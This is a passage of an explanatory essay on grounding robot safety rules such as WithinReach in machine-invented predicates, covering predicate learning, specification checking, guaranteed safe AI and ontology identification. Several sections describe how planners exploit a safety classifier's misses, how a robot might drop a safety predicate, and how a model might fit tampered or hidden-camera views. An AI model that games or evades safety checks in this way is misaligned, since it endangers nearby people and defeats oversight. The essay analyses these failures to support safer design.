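The robot asks about every atom with an entropy above 0.05, so it asks unless the networks are on average about 99% sure. To find good questions, it also simulates several sequences of actions and carries out the one whose states have the highest total entropy. In PickPlace1D, for example, it learns to put blocks partly over a target, because it isn't sure whether Covers applies there.

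Most of the robot's questions were about relations between objects. Covers accounted for 84% of them in PickPlace1D and On for 80% in block stacking, compared with 0.1% for GripperOpen. In three simulated environments, the robot solved about as many new tasks as one that asked about every atom in every state, but asked far fewer questions. In one PickPlace1D run, it solved nearly all the test tasks after 50 episodes of up to three actions each.

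A script answered all the robot's questions correctly. When Li and Silver made 5% of the answers wrong at random, the robot asked many more questions and solved fewer tasks. Real people's answers might cause more trouble than these random errors, because the robot asks mostly about borderline cases, where people are least sure and least consistent.

The method also depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. If all ten have learned to detect orange vests, they will all confidently predict that a visitor in a grey jacket is out of reach, and the robot won't ask. The robot can also ask only about predicates with meaningful names, since nobody could answer "Is P1_1 true?" Li and Silver suggest combining their method with predicate invention, and letting the robot drop any of the expert's predicates that don't help it plan. Dropping a safety predicate such as WithinReach would be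 a mistake, but the robot might do so because the predicate may not help with its own tasks.

### InterPreT: correcting predicates in words

An explanation can carry more information than a yes or no. *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns predicates from a person's remarks, for example that it can't lift a plate because the plate is too big for its gripper. The language model GPT-4 first works out which predicates a remark involves and whether they are true in the current state. It then writes a Python function for any new predicate. Finally, it compares the functions with what the person said and rewrites any that disagree. In one example, the code for "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the width of the lower one. A person pointed out that the red block was on the blue block, and GPT-4 changed the code to require only an overlap.

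Han and colleagues tried this in three simulated kitchen tasks, with three training runs each. The feedback in simulation came from templates, while on a real robot arm a person typed it. The hardest test tasks combined new objects with new goals:

| Simulated task | Feedback messages in each run | Hardest test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Storing objects | 17, 26, 18 | 100% |
| Setting a table | 31, 30, 55 | 37% |
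| Cooking a meal | 23, 22, 38 | 83% |

The average is 73%. Results for setting a table varied a lot between runs, but rose to 100% when the robot started with the predicates it had learned from storing objects. On the real arm, the robot solved 40% of the hardest tasks, but there were only ten of them. Many failures in storing objects came from the arm's movements rather than the predicates.

This is very little feedback compared with earlier active learning, including Li and Silver's, which Han and colleagues say needs at least 500 to 1,000 labels for each predicate. One reason is that a sentence can state a threshold directly. In a sample explanation from InterPreT's prompts, the robot must be within 1 metre of a plate to wash it, and the resulting predicate, obj_close_enough, is true below that distance. To learn the threshold from labels alone, the robot would need many examples on both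 sides of it.

The code can still measure the wrong thing. The functions available to GPT-4 for the real robot give the centre and overall size of each object. A predicate that used the distance to a person's centre would not account for an outstretched hand, and an overseer couldn't tell this from the phrase "within 1 metre". A current language model would write better code than GPT-4, but would still have to guess which distance the overseer meant.

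The timing of feedback is a bigger problem for safety. People comment only when the robot proposes an action it can't perform or wrongly believes it has reached its goal. A robot that moves while somebody is within reach may still do its task perfectly, so this mistake would never prompt feedback. Overseers would have to object to unsafe actions during training as if the robot couldn't perform them.

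The names of invented predicates can also vary between runs. When Han and colleagues varied the wording of the feedback, three runs produced obj_small_enough, obj_size_ok_for_gripper and obj_small_enough_for_gripper for the same concept. All three robots solved every test task, but a rule written for one would not have worked on the others without translation.

### A test plan for WithinReach

Suppose a robot has invented a neural predicate, P7, that takes a person and the robot as arguments, and an engineer suspects it means WithinReach. The overseers first need to define WithinReach, for example as "some part of the person's body is less than 1.3 metres from the robot's base, whether or not a camera can see it". Two of them then separately judge whether each of 100 photographs of borderline cases meets the definition. If they often disagree, they make the definition more precise or use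 measurements from a motion-tracking system instead of their own judgement.

The engineer then stages pairs of scenes with the robot switched off:

| Change to the scene | What P7 should do | Mistake this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A person standing at 1.4 metres stretches out an arm | Become true | P7 measures the distance to the torso |
| A person at 1 metre swaps an orange vest for a grey jacket | Stay true | P7 detects vests |
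| A person at 1 metre crouches behind a bench | Stay true | P7 needs to see the whole body |
| Somebody dims the lights, with a person at 1 metre | Stay true | P7 is brittle |
| A person at 1 metre walks away to 3 metres | Become false | P7 records that someone has been close |
| The robot picks up a tool 30 cm long, with a person at 1.4 metres | Stay false | None, but the definition may be wrong |

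In the last row, P7 would be correct under the definition, yet the tool could hit the person. The overseers may decide to add the length of whatever the robot is holding, and would then have to repeat the earlier steps.

If P7 fails several of these tests, it probably isn't WithinReach, and training a new classifier under that name is likely easier than repairing it. If it fails only one or two, the engineer looks for more cases of the same kind by varying distance, posture and clothing, and trains P7 on the overseers' answers. Randomly assigning vests and jackets then shows whether P7's numerical output still carries information about what people are wearing.

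The engineer estimates the error rates only after this, on new data. The sample should contain 300 separate occasions with somebody within reach and 300 without, spread over different people, shifts and kinds of work. If the object detector fails to detect a person, P7 has no value for that person, and the engineer should count this as a miss. If there are no misses in the first group, the miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. To allow for one miss and still reach that limit, the engineer would need about 475 occasions with somebody within reach. The number has to be chosen in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good would make the limit invalid.

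At 20 separate occasions a day, the first 300 would take 15 working days. Retraining P7 produces a different classifier, which needs its own test. The engineer can reuse the recorded occasions for that test unless the robot has trained on them.

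## Can a safety rule be written in predicates that a machine invented?

In bilevel planning, a bad predicate mostly wastes time, because the inner search rejects plans that don't work. A safety rule often has no such check. Its predicates must be right in rare states, where people tend to get hurt, and in whatever states the planner searches for, which ordinary tests reveal little about. They must also keep their meaning when engineers retrain the robot.

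### How a planner finds the one mistake

Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans for carrying a tray across a workshop, and in 100 of them the arm would hit somebody. The predicate in the safety rule flags 99 of these and misses one, so 901 plans pass. The predicate looks excellent because it classifies 999 of the 1,000 plans correctly.

Planners usually look for the plan that is best by some measure, such as the quickest one. If the missed unsafe plan is the best of the 901 by that measure, the planner will choose it every time, whereas a robot choosing at random would pick it about 0.1% of the time.

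The robot may well choose an unsafe plan that the predicate has missed, because going straight past a person is often quicker than going round. In the extreme case, all 100 unsafe plans are quicker than every safe one, and the robot hits somebody whenever the predicate misses at least one of them. With a miss rate of 1% and independent misses, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01%. To show that the predicate achieves this rate, an engineer would need about 30,000 test occasions without a miss, which would take 1,500 working days at 20 occasions a day.

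Real misses are rarely independent. If the predicate fails only when somebody crouches behind a bench, it will probably miss that person in all 100 plans or in none, and the chance of harm stays much closer to 1%.

After a false alarm, the planner moves on to the next-best plan, so an overseer can make the predicate cautious, for instance by counting everybody within 2 metres as within reach. This guards against small errors in distance but not against a detector that fails to detect a person, and in a crowded workshop it may rule out every plan. The planner could also choose at random among the 50 best plans that pass. It would then pick the missed unsafe plan 2% of the time instead of always, but the robot would work slightly more slowly.

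Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but differ from it once a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. The rule itself then adds no pressure to optimise, but the robot still has an incentive to save time, which leads it to the missed plan.

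### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each method has a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

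They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 is having none. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to the workshop robot:

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions | People watch the robot and say whether it looks safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Don't hurt anyone" |
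| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | The arm never exceeds a certain speed |
| 4 | Logical rules with neural networks for some human concepts | Never move while a neural WithinReach is true |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | A rule with invented predicates whose definitions people have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of physical injury |
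| 7 | Everything people want, in every context | None exists |

An invented predicate with a readable definition could reach level 5. A neural predicate such as IVNTR's P1_1 doesn't fit any level well. Level 4 predicates are also neural networks, but they are assumed to represent known human concepts.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably follows its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

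A good world model can still help with predicates, because an engineer can define WithinReach inside it by people's true positions instead of by what the camera detects. The classifier then becomes part of the system under test, and the model has to include how often the classifier misses somebody, which engineers can measure and dispute. But the model also has to contain the right people, because a proof about it won't protect the night cleaners if nobody included them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods that aim to preserve human choices presuppose a model that already includes the relevant stakeholders and consequences.

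Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas discussed here, a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and has a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which include robots and power grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

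Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18m has moved to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that the programme will finish at the end of 2027. The programme had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but she now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

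The move to cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty with predicates. The rule "This program never writes outside its own memory" refers to addresses, which a computer can compare exactly without a camera or a classifier. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes robots working near people, but success with software would not solve the problem of grounding WithinReach.

### Rules in the overseer's own words

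One proposal for robots is that people should supply the vocabulary. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that communication between people and machines should be for people's benefit, so it should use symbols that already mean something to them. They see little reason to expect the abstractions a machine creates for itself to align with human ones.

One system explains an opaque planner's decisions using concepts that the user supplies. The user names some concepts and gives positive and negative examples of each, which the system uses to train classifiers. It then runs the planner's model many times to work out which of these concepts are preconditions for each action. If it can't explain a decision with them, it treats the vocabulary as incomplete.

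That warning is useful, but a safety rule doesn't provide one. If the vocabulary has no word for hot objects, the rules will allow the robot to hand somebody a hot pan. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that most vocabularies will be incomplete and that any learned grounding will be "noisy at best".

Planning robots already use a few human words, such as On and OnTable, as goal predicates. Overseers could write their rules using only these, and then it wouldn't matter whether the invented predicates matched human concepts.

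Goal predicates describe results, which limits the safety rules they can express. Suppose a robot has to move a kettle of boiling water from the counter to the table. Its abstract plan has three states: the kettle is on the counter, then in the gripper, then on the table. A rule written with the predicate On can forbid putting the kettle on a chair, but not swinging it past somebody's face, because the swing happens between two abstract states and neither state includes the face.

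People would have to add WithinReach themselves, but the planner's operators wouldn't need to include it. In bilevel planning, the inner search could reject any movement that breaks the rule. It normally compares states only at the end of each action, so engineers would also have to make it check positions along the way. If a guest were sitting beside the table, the outer search might keep proposing plans that the inner search then rejected, because the outer search's predicates couldn't represent why they failed. This would slow the robot down, which is much better than letting it burn someone.

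Human vocabulary settles what the rule is supposed to mean, but the classifier would still be open to the selection problem, so it might be wrong in the plans that the robot prefers.

### Rules that the machine writes and people read

The machine could instead produce rules that people can read and inspect. Inductive logic programming suits this approach because an engineer can delete a bad clause from a learned program or add a missing one. To check that the program implies some property, the engineer adds the property's negation and has a theorem prover look for a contradiction.

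A readable invented predicate also has an advantage that makes its match with human concepts less important. Suppose a program has learned when a robot is dangerous:

```
danger(R) ← inv1(R,X), within_reach(P,R)
inv1(R,X) ← holding(R,X), sharp(X)
inv1(R,X) ← holding(R,X), hot(X)
```

No single English word means "holding something sharp or hot", but an overseer doesn't need one. Replacing inv1 with its definition gives

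```
danger(R) ← holding(R,X), sharp(X), within_reach(P,R)
danger(R) ← holding(R,X), hot(X), within_reach(P,R)
```

The longer rule no longer contains the invented predicate, so only the background predicates still need to match human concepts. It also survives retraining better. If the robot's new tasks involve no hot objects, the program may learn a version of inv1 without its last clause. A rule that used inv1 would then stop covering hot pans even though nobody had edited it, while the longer rule would stay the same.

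Replacing predicates with their definitions has limits. The definitions can grow very quickly, as with the family relations earlier. If a predicate's definition refers to itself, as "ancestor" does, the replacement never ends. And a neural predicate has no definition to put in its place.

ILP works best when the data are already in symbols, and changing a single example can make it produce a completely different program. Engineers can add a neural network to turn images into symbols, but the network is not readable the way the rules are.

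### How well do people check formal rules?

Inspection helps only if people notice when a rule is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with 62 people, including researchers in formal methods. Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves, written in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about what must happen and when. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. The concepts were all familiar: a flag, a home area and opponents to avoid.

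Each person classified 30 specifications as valid, impossible for any plan to satisfy, or allowing plans that lose. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan. An overseer who did this would approve the kind of rule that a planner can exploit.

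Translating the symbols into English did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the researchers.

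The participants were new to the task and had little at stake, so professional checkers might do better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by having people work more actively with the specifications. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither active learning nor feedback made a significant difference. But experience doesn't remove every error. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied both learners and researchers and found several misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related language.

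A correct proof may rest on a wrong specification. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer compared 300 formal descriptions of programming problems with the original English. The review and the attempts at proof together found errors in 22 descriptions, nine of which already had a theorem proved about them. The reviewer checked each problem part by part and had to support every reported error with a test case that exposed it. This is much more careful than reading a formula and deciding whether it looks right, which may explain why the review found so many errors.

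Language models can do some of the checking. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) has one model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model judge whether the translation and the request express the same guarantee. This should catch a missing "not" or a rule that is too narrow. It wouldn't catch a bad classifier, because a rule about WithinReach translates into the same English whatever the classifier detects. To catch that, the translating model would also have to read the classifier's code, which wouldn't help if the classifier were a neural network.

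No tool can determine what the overseer meant. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

### Learning rules from examples and accidents

People may be better at judging cases than at writing or reading formulas. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants described how they wanted objects arranged and also demonstrated it. They tended to disagree that the specification they gave directly captured their intent, but to agree that the one a program inferred from their demonstrations captured it.

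*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a program that asks a person to label sequences of events as acceptable or not. Each answer rules out every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each question halved the remaining candidates, 20 answers would be enough to find one formula among a million, but a single wrong answer could eliminate the correct formula.

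*CEDAR* (2026) carries the same risk. Its program learned each rule for the game Minecraft, such as "sleep at night", from four to eight human counterexamples. One of the researchers supplied all the counterexamples, so the experiments don't show what happens when people interpret a rule differently.

Accident reports are another source of cases. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learned rules about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. A language model turned 300 incident reports into logical facts, and a vision-language model did the same with pictures of normal airport traffic. Popper, an ILP system by Cropper and Morel, then searched for rules that covered the incidents but none of the normal scenes.

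The extracted facts contained mistakes, so World2Rules first paired each report with a normal scene and discarded pairs for which Popper could find no rule. It then added the remaining pairs one at a time, keeping only the data that a single set of rules could explain perfectly. The result was 15 rules, such as

```
collision(A,B) ← landing_runway(B,R), cross_runway(A,R)
```

which means that two aircraft are in danger of colliding if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing. Anyone can read this, and it corresponds to a recognised type of incursion.

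The rules flagged 39 of the 44 dangerous test cases and none of the 44 harmless ones, an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules learned from only 10 reports flagged 16 of the dangerous cases. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%, though a current model would probably do better.

Five misses out of 44 are still a lot for a safety rule, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be nearly a quarter. The researchers wrote their own rules with the same predicates and got every case right, so the vocabulary did not cause the misses. They entered the facts for the test cases by hand, so the scores don't include mistakes in reading a report or an image.

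Some of the misses may come from the final step of World2Rules, which deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many incidents as the broadest rule. If the broadest rule covers 100 incidents, this step deletes a rule that covers 19, even if no other rule covers them. This removes rules that came from errors in the data, but it can also remove a rule about a rare kind of accident. The paper proves that deleting rules preserves safety, but it defines "safe" as never flagging a normal scene. For an overseer, missing a collision is the more important error, and deleting rules can only make it more common.

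Experts, not the machine, supplied the predicates, in a fixed list of 13 that has none for speed, distance or time. Somebody else therefore has to check that the landing and the crossing in the rule above happen at the same moment. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer suggest letting the system learn new predicates in future. It could then express more kinds of danger, but people would have to check what the new predicates meant.

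### Translating between two vocabularies

A third proposal is to let the overseer and the machine each keep their own vocabulary and have a program learn to translate between them. If the robot has invented predicates P1 to P40, the translator computes the overseer's predicate WithinReach from their values. After retraining the robot, engineers would have to replace the translator but could keep the overseer's rules.

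Ontology identification is the task of finding the part of a machine's model that corresponds to a human concept. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model is built from. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an early version of the problem. An agent's goals refer to the states of one model of the world, but the agent comes to believe that a different model is more accurate, so it has to work out what its old goals mean in the new terms. The paper offers a method, which it describes as ad hoc, for a limited class of models.

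The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the problem better known in 2021 with *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report's main example is a machine that predicts what cameras will show. Somebody could tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the machine's model of the world might include the tampering even though nobody watching could tell. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between that model and a human one.

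The same thing could happen with WithinReach. Suppose engineers train a translator on 1,000 video clips that overseers have labeled. It could learn "a person is within reach" or "somebody watching this video would think that a person is within reach". The two differ when a person is hidden behind a bench, but the overseers can't see that person either, so both translators fit all 1,000 labels, and more clips wouldn't help. A planner would make matters worse, because a route that keeps people out of the camera's view counts as safe under the second translator.

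People can check whether WithinReach holds by staging scenes and tracking motion. ARC is concerned with cases where people have no better way of finding out, which may be common for a concept like harm. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a further doubt. If a program could identify human concepts from a small set of factual answers, and this required understanding human values, where would it have got the information about those values?

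The form of the translation matters too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines a linear translation between ontologies, in which each feature of one is a weighted sum of features of the other. A linear translation is easy to learn and inspect, but it can't express every relationship. In the Lights Out puzzle, suppose bit 1 means "light 1 is on" and bit 2 means "exactly one of lights 1 and 2 is on". Light 2 is then on when exactly one of the two bits is true, and no weighted sum of the bits gives that answer in all four cases.

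*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) doubts that existing words are enough and proposes new ones for people and machines to share. It predicts that even the concepts they seem to have in common will differ when examined carefully. A new word might describe P1_1 more accurately than HandEmpty does, but overseers would have to learn it first.

Sometimes no translation exists. Engineers can show this by finding two scenes that match on all of P1 to P40, but with a person within reach in one and across the room in the other. Any translator that uses only the 40 predicates must give the same answer for both scenes, so it will be wrong about one. Such pairs should be easy to find for a robot whose tasks never depended on where people stood. The engineers would then have to train a separate classifier for WithinReach, the overseer's original term, on the robot's sensor data.
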